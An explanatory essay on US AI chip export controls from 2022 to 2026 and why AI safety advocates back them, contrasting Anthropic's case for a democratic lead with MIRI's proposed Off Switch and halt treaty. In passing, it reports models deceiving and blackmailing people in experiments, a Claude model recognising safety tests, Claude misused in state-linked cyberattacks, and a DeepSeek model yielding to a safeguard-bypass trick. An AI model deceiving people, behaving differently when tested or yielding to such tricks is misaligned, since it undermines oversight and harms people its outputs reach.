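# Why AI safety advocates support chip export controls for different reasons

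## What the chip controls restrict and who backs them on safety grounds

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. These restrictions are export controls, laws that require companies to get a government licence before selling listed goods or technology abroad. The current controls date from October 2022, and both the Biden and Trump administrations have rewritten them since. Many people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe support the controls, but for different reasons. Some want democracies to stay ahead of China while companies build powerful AI. Others want nobody to build it, and they value the restrictions because whoever controls the chip supply could enforce a halt.

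### Why so few companies can supply the chips

Developers train a modern AI model by running examples through a large network of numbers and repeatedly adjusting the numbers until the outputs improve. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition on big tables, and most of the calculations can be done at the same time. An ordinary processor works through a few streams of instructions very quickly, while an AI chip does an enormous number of simple calculations at once. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that this makes the chip suited to both training a model and running it afterwards. People in the field call the computing power used for either task "compute".

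Compute is easier to restrict than the other things an AI developer needs. Researchers change employers and published methods spread quickly across borders, but chips are physical goods that have to be manufactured and shipped, and very few companies can make them.

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips that AI developers want. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, including the H200, the chip at the centre of the past year's disputes. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes TSMC as the world's largest contract chipmaker. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use light to project circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. The processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and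 supply it with data fast enough to avoid idle time. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make almost all HBM.

A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain held by so few firms or countries that they can cut others off. Opinions differ on which one constrains China most. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that some experts see high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as a key chokepoint for Chinese AI chips, including the Ascend series from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026), from the advocacy arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, lists HBM, advanced packaging (joining processor and memory into one unit) and processor manufacturing. It adds that the United States has little direct leverage over the first two. Both views can be right, since a shortage can hurt China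 even where Washington has few ways to prolong it.

### How a licence works

Most of these companies are foreign, but American law can reach them through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the act, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The act covers foreign-made items that contain more than a minimal share of American content. The foreign direct product rule extends coverage to items made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. BIS used the rule against Huawei's chip suppliers in 2020 and has widened it since. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can need permission from Washington.

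An exporter checks the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If these together require a licence, the exporter applies for one, and BIS decides together with other agencies. The outcome depends heavily on the standard of review. Under a "presumption of denial", the agencies start from the assumption that they will refuse, and some lawyers regard this as effectively a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Under "case-by-case" review, the agencies weigh each application. The US government can therefore open or close a trade by changing the standard of review, without changing the list of controlled goods.

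BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that need licences for goods that other buyers in the same country can get without one. The list can be evaded because it covers only the named parts of a company, and Chinese firms have restructured to avoid it. Huawei, for example, sold its Honor business to a government consortium in November 2020, and Honor then resumed dealing with American suppliers.

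Controls on chips limit how much compute a Chinese company can buy this year, but a licence can undo them within months. Controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips China can make for itself. They take years to have much effect, but the effect lasts, because a factory that has gone without the right tools cannot catch up quickly once they arrive. Each kind of control also covers a weakness in the other, since China would try to get around chip controls alone by making its own chips, and equipment controls alone by buying chips abroad.

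Equipment controls depend on allies more than chip controls do. The Netherlands and Japan both produce key machinery for the Chinese market, so a bill introduced in April 2026 seeks to bring their rules into line with American ones, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026). Many supporters want controls on both chips and equipment. McGuire, in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House subcommittee, ranks the two together among the most powerful tools the United States has for keeping its lead in AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also opposes selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

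### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first of the present rules on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and equipment for making advanced chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restates the military concern behind the rules, that China could use the chips, and AI models trained on them, to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems.

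Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that fell below the threshold because it cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS switched to measuring total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and how densely the chip packs that performance. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had fewer processing cores but fast memory, making it better suited to running models than to training them.

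The next round, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), took effect on 2 December 2024. The bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging equipment, and added 140 more Chinese organisations to the Entity List.

By then concern had shifted to third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, appeared on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It sorted the world into three tiers. Eighteen close partners could buy freely, most other countries would face caps on total computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, the trained numbers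 that make up a model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it, including the control on weights, in November 2026.

In the spring of 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip in China. In August the administration approved the sales on the condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. Beijing then raised security concerns about the chip.

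On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January 2026 by moving such chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that no American customer will wait longer because of the sale, and its total shipments to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples first. Routing the chips through the United States also lets the government collect a 25% import tariff on them. The tariff's legality is open to argument because the 2018 act forbids fees in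 connection with export licences.

Few H200s have reached Chinese data centres. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. In November, its interim chief executive said that shipments had stopped but gave no reason. According to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government has withheld approval for large-scale imports while it tries to reduce Chinese companies' reliance on American technology. In late 2026, China seems to have limited sales of this one chip more tightly than the United States did.

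The newest rule covers rented computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that since 2009 BIS had held that providing computing power over a network is not an export, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips abroad that nobody could lawfully ship to it. Since 19 November 2026 an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre, anywhere, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI. Data centres that already serve such customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that advanced chips bound for Indonesia,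 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences too, with an exclusion for American-headquartered buyers.

As of December 2026, Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips remain almost entirely barred from China, the H200 and weaker chips are available case by case, and renting chips at large scale requires permission. Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking equipment are also still in place.

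### The lead argument and the halt argument

The AI safety concepts of misalignment and superintelligence explain why people with no particular interest in China policy care about chip controls. A misaligned AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers train a model by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than writing out its goals, and the model can learn to score well without learning what they wanted. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A misaligned chatbot is mostly a nuisance, but people might be unable to correct or switch off a misaligned superintelligence.

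The lead argument for chip controls is that democracies should stay ahead of China in AI. Its proponents expect somebody to build extremely powerful AI fairly soon, and think the first to do so may gain a lasting military and economic advantage. An authoritarian state could use that advantage to entrench itself at home and coerce others abroad. Proponents see compute as the area where democracies are furthest ahead, and think selling chips gives that advantage away. They connect the lead to safety because a developer that is a year ahead, rather than a week, can spend months on testing and alignment without losing its lead.

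The halt argument for chip export controls is that control over chips makes an international stop to dangerous AI development enforceable. Its supporters think that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that nobody is likely to learn in time. They therefore expect whoever builds one to lose control of it, and think the builder's nationality hardly matters. Governments would have to agree to stop, and each would need to know that the others had stopped. Chips make that imaginable because training a frontier model takes very large numbers of them, they come from a handful of factories, and the data centers that house them draw enormous amounts of power. Export controls create some of the systems needed to track and withhold chips, but a halt would require more, since the controls leave American companies free to build whatever they like at home.

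Which argument for chip controls appeals to a person depends largely on how hard they think alignment is. Let *p* be the chance that a careful developer keeps control of the superintelligence it builds. Building it before China does is valuable only if the developer keeps control, so the value of a lead falls with *p*. At *p* = 0.9, the main concern is who builds superintelligence, but at *p* = 0.1, a democratic developer would probably lose control, much as an authoritarian one would, so the main concern is whether anyone builds it at all.

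This is only a tendency. Someone who puts *p* very low may still think that China would never sign a halt, or would cheat on it, and settle for a lead as the best available option. Someone else may think that *p* itself rises when a developer has more time to be careful, which gives a pessimist a reason to want a lead and an optimist a reason to slow down. Beliefs about timing also matter. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and Tal Feldman argued in January 2026 that much of chip policy depends on whether AI is heading towards superintelligence or a long plateau. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) adopted that framing, judged that progress had flattened, and concluded that looser controls made sense. Models released since then have made its judgement about progress out of date, but it is still reasonable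 to link the case for controls to timing, since a person who expects superintelligence in thirty years has much less reason to accept the drawbacks of strict controls today.

### Supporters with other reasons

AI safety advocates did not create these rules and are not their only supporters. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a Substack essay that defends the controls as a way to reduce existential risk, concedes that China hawks and protectionists back the same policy for different reasons. Hawks regard China as a hostile or unethical state and want to deny it military and economic strength. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House panel in April 2026 that selling China cutting-edge AI chips was like "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race" (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026).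 When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee about chip smuggling on 3 December 2026, the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat both opened with national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

Protectionists want to shield American business. The January 2026 rule reflects their concerns by putting American customers first in line for chips and capping China's share.

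Neither group needs a view about alignment. The same Substack essay points out that even people who agree that only a few actors should control powerful AI will disagree about which ones, and that American researchers tend to assume it should be their own country and its allies. Hawks assume this openly, which makes them natural partners for people who make the lead argument, at least until someone proposes using the lead to slow down. Their partnership with people who make the halt argument is more awkward, because that argument ends in a treaty that would bind American companies as well as Chinese ones.

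## The argument for keeping a democratic lead

The argument for keeping a democratic lead is a chain of four claims. Chip controls limit how much compute Chinese companies can get. Companies with less compute build weaker models. Weaker Chinese models give democracies a lead. The arrival of very powerful AI goes better if democracies are ahead when it happens.

Supporters expect three benefits from the lead. It would keep authoritarian states from setting the terms on which the technology arrives, give developers time for safety work because they would not be in a close race with a foreign rival, and improve talks with China by letting democracies negotiate from a position of strength. Hawks care mostly about who sets the terms, while people who fear misalignment care most about the time for safety work. That benefit also depends on the most conditions being met.

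The fullest public version of the argument comes from Amodei's essays, beginning in October 2024, and from his company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

### Why fewer chips should mean weaker models

In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei starts from scaling laws, the finding that models improve smoothly as developers train them with more compute. For illustration, he says a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

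Amodei was responding to DeepSeek's release of models that came close to American ones on some tasks, apparently for far less money. Many people had concluded that chips no longer mattered so much. Amodei replied that falling costs are normal. A technique that halves the compute needed cuts the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million, and he guessed that such improvements were reducing the cost of a given ability about fourfold a year. But smarter models are worth so much, he argued, that companies keep spending the same amount or more to train better ones. American companies also adopt any techniques that Chinese companies discover. On this reasoning, efficiency gains help everyone, and the company with more chips stays ahead.

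Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) adds that finding better techniques takes experiments, which require compute. A lab with more chips should therefore find more of the improvements, and this advantage should grow as AI models do more of the research.

On this argument, the controls can work even if some chips are smuggled, because they only have to stop very large purchases. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which cost roughly $1 billion, and Amodei thought it likely that some had been smuggled. But he expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but they would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

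By May 2026 Anthropic was more worried about leaks. In its paper, it blamed three for keeping Chinese labs close behind: smuggled chips, chips rented in data centres abroad, and distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities cheaply. Anthropic argued that if governments closed these routes, democracies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, compared with "at least several months" when it wrote. That range is a judgement, and the paper offers no calculation to support it. The November 2026 rule on remote access has since targeted the rented chips. How much the shortage of compute has held Chinese models back is disputed.

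Even if each of these steps holds, it holds only for a while. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China and technology, in February 2025 that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years. He called that span almost irrelevant because he expected the contest over powerful AI in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that, if the trend continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. The argument for keeping a lead depends heavily on these short timelines, because if such AI doesn't arrive until 2040, the lead could run out before it is needed.

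### Who sets the terms

Amodei's original case was about power between states. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its own supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain robust military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. It would also share the benefits of AI with a widening circle of countries that support its strategy, which he calls the carrot and compares to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would grow isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and taking the deal. Amodei presented this as his current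 guess at the best approach, and hoped it might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell.

This proposal goes far beyond staying ahead. Delaying China's access to chips is only one part of it, and a person could support that part while rejecting the pursuit of military superiority.

Amodei's essay on DeepSeek applied the same idea to two possible worlds. If China gets millions of chips, the world becomes bipolar, with what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" on each side. He doubted this balance would last, because China could direct more talent, capital and attention to military uses and has a larger industrial base. If China cannot get the chips, the world is unipolar, at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies have such AI. Amodei thought a temporary lead might become lasting, because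 AI can help build better AI. He added in a footnote that the goal is to prevent authoritarian states from gaining military dominance, and that everyone should share in the medical and scientific benefits.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei argues that two of the usual defences against a stronger rival may be unreliable. Nuclear deterrence might fail because powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. Countermeasures such as defensive drones and better computer security would need AI about as good as the attacker's, so they would still depend on who has the best AI. He also argues that a stable balance between blocs would be bad because each government could still use AI to repress its own people. According to Anthropic, authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish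 everyone else, and AI could do that work for them.

Most of this is conjecture about systems that do not exist yet, but a head start has mattered in one real case. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities on its own and chain them into attacks. With that access, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese state could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. The example is persuasive because a lead of only a few months was enough to help the defenders, and because the benefit did not depend on solving alignment.

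*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in the magazine Current Affairs, criticizes Amodei's picture of good democracies against bad autocracies as simplistic. It argues that a country's system of government is an internal matter, and that a foreign government deciding whether to fear a new weapon should ask whether its owner is aggressive. The article describes the United States under President Trump as very aggressive.

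The criticism works against an argument based on regime type alone, so supporters need evidence about China's conduct abroad. They have some evidence of espionage. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it confidently linked to the Chinese state, using Claude's coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. The AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. On military conquest, supporters can point mostly to possibilities. Amodei also accepts part of the worry about democracies themselves. He writes that the tools they need against autocracies could "create tyranny in our own countries", and he wants firm bans on domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, which a lead would not bring about. In *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, a 404 Media writer would choose an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one if forced to, but objects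 that these are not the only options.

Anthropic's case to Congress rested almost entirely on power and values. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). He urged senators to keep the H200 chip out of China, six days before President Trump approved its sale there, and warned that looser controls would come to be judged as harshly as the decision to admit China to the World Trade Organization. On safety, he noted that leading Chinese labs do not routinely publish tests for misalignment, but he did not argue that American developers need a lead so that they have time to be careful. The testimony could therefore help build a coalition that includes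 senators with no interest in alignment, but it gave the subcommittee no reason to slow AI development once the lead was secure.

### Time for safety work

Amodei gave the safety version of the argument most plainly in the ChinaTalk interview. If the United States and China are evenly matched at every stage, he said, both will rationally keep pushing, because the technology has so much economic and military value. Each must worry that the other will dominate it or build something unsafe. If the United States were two years ahead, it could spend perhaps six months making sure its systems are safe and still be ahead.

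A country can widen its lead by speeding up, which takes away time that developers need for caution, or by holding its rival back, which does not. Amodei finds export controls so attractive because they hold the rival back, easing a trade-off between safety and security that he otherwise considers severe. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the result a "buffer" that democracies can "spend" on building AI more carefully.

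Anthropic expects that in a close race, private companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hold back from regulating for fear of falling behind. Amodei told ChinaTalk that opponents of American safety bills had argued that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and he thought they were right. With a large enough lead, that argument would no longer hold, and American companies could slow down together because one law can bind them all. He saw no such law between the United States and China, and compared their relations to anarchy.

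The hope that a lead will improve talks with China is less developed. In the entente strategy, isolation eventually makes the deal attractive to adversaries. Anthropic makes the milder claim that productive engagement on safety is most likely when the United States has a large advantage in capabilities. Amodei expected little from diplomacy when he spoke to ChinaTalk. He imagined treaties or shared goals making things perhaps 10% safer, unless somebody produced really compelling evidence of danger to every country. It is unclear whether Beijing would respond to weakness by bargaining.

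The three benefits of a lead conflict. Democracies have to keep the lead to stay militarily superior, but slowing down for safety work uses it up, and negotiators may have to trade some of it for a deal with China. Amodei admits this, but neither he nor Anthropic has said how a government should divide the lead among these uses.

### The premise that alignment fits inside the lead

Supporters seldom say so, but the safety benefit depends on developers being able to learn to align a superintelligence, or at least make good progress on it, in the time the lead gives them.

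A little notation helps to test this. Suppose democracies lead by *L* months and will not let their lead fall below a reserve of *R* months. They can then spend at most *L* − *R* months on extra care. Let *T* be the extra time that developers need before they can keep control of what they build. The lead prevents a disaster only if

0 < *T* ≤ *L* − *R*.

If *T* is zero, developers would have kept control anyway, and if *T* is larger than *L* − *R*, they lose control despite the lead, only somewhat later. In Amodei's example, *L* is 24 and *R* is 18, so the lead prevents a loss of control only if alignment needs between zero and six months of extra work. Using the same share, a quarter, of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for in 2028 would provide three to six months.

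That is a narrow window, and nobody has a good estimate of *T*. Amodei believes there is "now a good chance" that work on understanding and steering models will succeed in time. His essay contains evidence for and against this. Anthropic's researchers have caught models deceiving and blackmailing people in experiments, and they fixed at least one such problem by changing the model's instructions, which is the kind of progress trial and error should produce. But the essay also reports that one Claude model recognised some of its safety tests as tests. A developer who spends six months on caution needs to know whether it worked, which is very hard to tell if a model behaves well only when it detects a test.

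Critics also doubt that trial and error can work on such a schedule. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, quotes Harlan Stewart's complaint that AI companies predict superhuman minds within a few years yet suggest that this leaves enough time for an iterative approach. Mowshowitz adds that Amodei's country of geniuses would immediately start to improve itself. If so, the hardest part of the alignment problem comes just when events move fastest, and developers may learn little about what comes after that point from six months of work before it.

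Supporters can rely on a weaker premise, that six months of careful work would lower the risk even if it didn't solve alignment. If that work cut the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 25%, to use illustrative figures, it would be worth an enormous amount. This seems to me the better version of the argument.

This argument requires only that extra care helps somewhat, not that a breakthrough arrives by a deadline. But the benefit is smaller, and anyone who finds the remaining 25% intolerable will keep looking for something better than a lead.

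If American developers have a two-year lead and spend six months of it on safety work, Chinese developers still reach the same dangerous level about 18 months later. A well-aligned American system would not make the Chinese one safe, so the United States would have to turn its lead into a lasting advantage, strike a deal, or get Chinese labs to adopt whatever safety methods it had found. Amodei has suggested versions of all three, and told ChinaTalk that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods. Copying is the easiest of the three, but it requires good relations between the two research communities.

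### Whether anyone would spend the lead

Countries and companies that are ahead may keep racing. Mowshowitz supports export controls and has no AI company to promote, but he thinks an aggressively adversarial framing makes good outcomes less likely, and he reads Amodei's essay as essentially a commitment to racing. So a person can want China to have fewer chips without supporting the rest of Amodei's entente strategy.

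The favourable scenario in Anthropic's 2028 paper gives this worry some support. In it, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing", and American labs keep releasing models that are far better than their previous ones. Democracies use the time to set rules and norms, but no developer gives up any of this lead by stopping or slowing down to do safety work. Chhabra likewise asked the Senate to keep the lead as large as possible, a goal that sets no point at which the lead is large enough.

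Keeping chips from China does nothing about the race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a company that is two years ahead of DeepSeek may be only two weeks ahead of an American competitor. Amodei's answer is the common legal framework. By his own account, though, American policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation by January 2026, because there is so much money in AI. In June 2026 he went further and proposed that governments should be able to keep dangerous models off the market, as Ryan (2026) summarises in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*.

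The best reply to these objections is that a lead makes caution possible, even though it doesn't guarantee it. Fear of China would defeat any serious safety law if the two countries were level, but such a law has a chance if the United States is ahead. This is plausible, but the early evidence is not encouraging. In January 2025 Amodei judged that DeepSeek's model was close to American models 7 to 10 months older. By that estimate the United States was already ahead, yet legislators were still hearing that it could not risk slowing down. A two-year lead might weaken that argument where a lead of several months did not, but nobody has tested this, and politicians can always describe a lead as fragile.

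### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so a policy that weakens them may be good for its business. Suspicion of its motives extends beyond chips. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, host Michael Froman told Amodei that a cynic would call the company's talk of a mission "all marketing".

The 2028 paper gives some support to the cynical view that Anthropic's policy proposals serve its business. Besides tighter chip controls, Anthropic asks Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal and asks the administration to keep promoting American AI abroad. The first would help Anthropic protect its products, and the second would help it sell them. Export promotion has little to do with gaining time for safety work. The argument for it is that the country whose AI the world uses will shape the rules, which also suits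 the interests of any American AI company.

Anthropic answers by pointing to the business it has given up. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies worldwide that are majority-owned by firms based in China, and Chhabra told the Senate that this put national security ahead of "near-term profit interest". Anthropic did lose customers, but the policy may also protect its longer-term profits, since some of those customers might have used Claude to build competing products. Chhabra also suggested that the government extend such restrictions to the whole sector, which would have kept rivals from picking up the business.

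Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Nvidia has an equally obvious interest in loose controls, and there are people with no commercial stake on both sides. But Anthropic's interest is a reason to check the claims for which it is the main authority, such as the 12 to 24 month lead, and to ask whether each of its requests is justified by safety or only by competition.

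### Whether an American superintelligence would be safer

Supporters argue that American labs take more care, in response to the objection that an uncontrollable superintelligence is just as dangerous whoever builds it. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested models using a common trick for getting around safeguards and found that one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese labs also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone strip out the safeguards.

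These differences are large and matter for terrorism and cybercrime, but they concern misuse, where a model does what a malicious person asks, rather than misalignment. A low score for helping criminals is very weak evidence about whether a far more capable successor would stay under control. The figures support the view that American labs are more careful, but they do not establish that this care would be enough.

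The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI, calls the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argues that it goes against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental work.) He has also described a split among people who work on AI safety. One camp, which he labels "Race to superintelligence safely", typically argues that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own side had better build it.

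In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He writes that the recipe for building AI is too simple, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, with no meaningful mechanism to enforce a halt. The argument for keeping a lead depends largely on the claim that a halt is unworkable, because a lead that gives developers six more months looks better than a dead heat but worse than a halt that works.

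Yet the same essay describes chips and chipmaking tools as the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and says that withholding them could slow autocracies for a few years. If a handful of governments can slow China this way against its will, they already have part of an enforcement mechanism that they could in principle apply to everyone.

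## The argument for preparing an international halt

People who want an international halt instead think that, because chips are a bottleneck, governments should build up their control over the supply now and avoid giving that control away, so that they could enforce a halt in every country.

The most detailed version of this argument comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit founded in 2000. MIRI worked mainly on technical alignment research until 2023, when it began shifting to policy and public communication.

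### Why every country would have to stop

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can tell from a trained model's weights, which number in the hundreds of billions or more, why it made a choice or how it would act in a new situation. Developers have not yet solved easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into breaking their rules. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

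The premise that superintelligence would be a catastrophe whoever built it has a stronger and a weaker version. MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal, published in May 2026, gives the stronger one, that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. On this view, as MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), "nobody wins in a race to be the first to lose control". Scher and colleagues also argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify a halt, because governments tolerate nothing close to that risk in the nuclear industry. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. This weaker version will persuade more people,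 but it supports a halt less firmly.

The team wants a global halt because it thinks a partial one would be too short. If the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The team wants the option of a halt lasting decades. It accepts that five years might lower the risk substantially, but doubts that anyone can be confident that would be enough.

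The disagreement with people who want a lead is therefore largely about *T*, the extra time developers need to keep control of what they build. Amodei's example gives developers six months. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher estimated that racing ahead of China would gain only a couple of months. If *T* is ten years, no plausible lead is long enough.

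### Why they start with chips

Ideally a treaty would ban dangerous capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The amount of computation used in training is a rough proxy for capability, and inspectors can measure it in advance.

Chips are also hard to hide in large numbers. One H100, the Nvidia chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit, draws about 700 watts, and a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and waste heat. The team thinks intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. New chips are even easier to track because only a handful of factories make them.

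MIRI's *Summary* of its research agenda calls control of compute very promising because the supply chain is brittle, but warns that it would become much less promising if the supply chain expanded before governments acted. For people who want a halt, this is the main reason to prepare before countries agree to one.

### The Off Switch

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish the ability to stop AI development from the decision to stop it. They call the ability an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. A "Halt" is a global moratorium on frontier AI that would last until developers could justify confidence that continuing would not cause a catastrophe. Because they see too little political will for a Halt, they ask governments to build the Off Switch so that a Halt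 remains possible.

An Off Switch would have to let governments respond quickly to an emergency, such as an AI system acting outside human control, then hold a temporary pause while they negotiated, and finally sustain a moratorium that might last decades. Barnett and Scher think the field would need the long moratorium to mature, though they note that many people support emergency powers alone.

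Barnett and Scher compare a Halt with three other paths. In the "US National Project", which they base partly on Amodei's writing, the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present arrangement, in which companies make most decisions. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold each other back by threatening to attack AI projects. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under a Halt, medium under Threat of Sabotage, and high under the other two. They also rate the risks of war and of locking in a bad political order as high under the National Project. These ratings are their judgements and follow closely from the premise that alignment is very hard.

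Supporting the Off Switch requires less than supporting a treaty. A government that fears terrorists with AI-designed weapons could build it without having any view about misalignment. But one country could build much of it alone and use it only against rivals. Barnett and Scher want multilateral enforcement, partly to limit abuse by authoritarian governments. Without such enforcement, an Off Switch could become a tool of the National Project they reject.

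### The draft agreement

In November 2025 the team published the text of a possible treaty, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. The United States and China would form its Executive Council, which could make new decisions only by consensus. A technical body would run inspections and adjust the limits, and either country could veto its decisions. The body's director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

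The central limits apply to training runs. They are in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums that a chip performs.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer hands over code and data for review, uses only approved methods, and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
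| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

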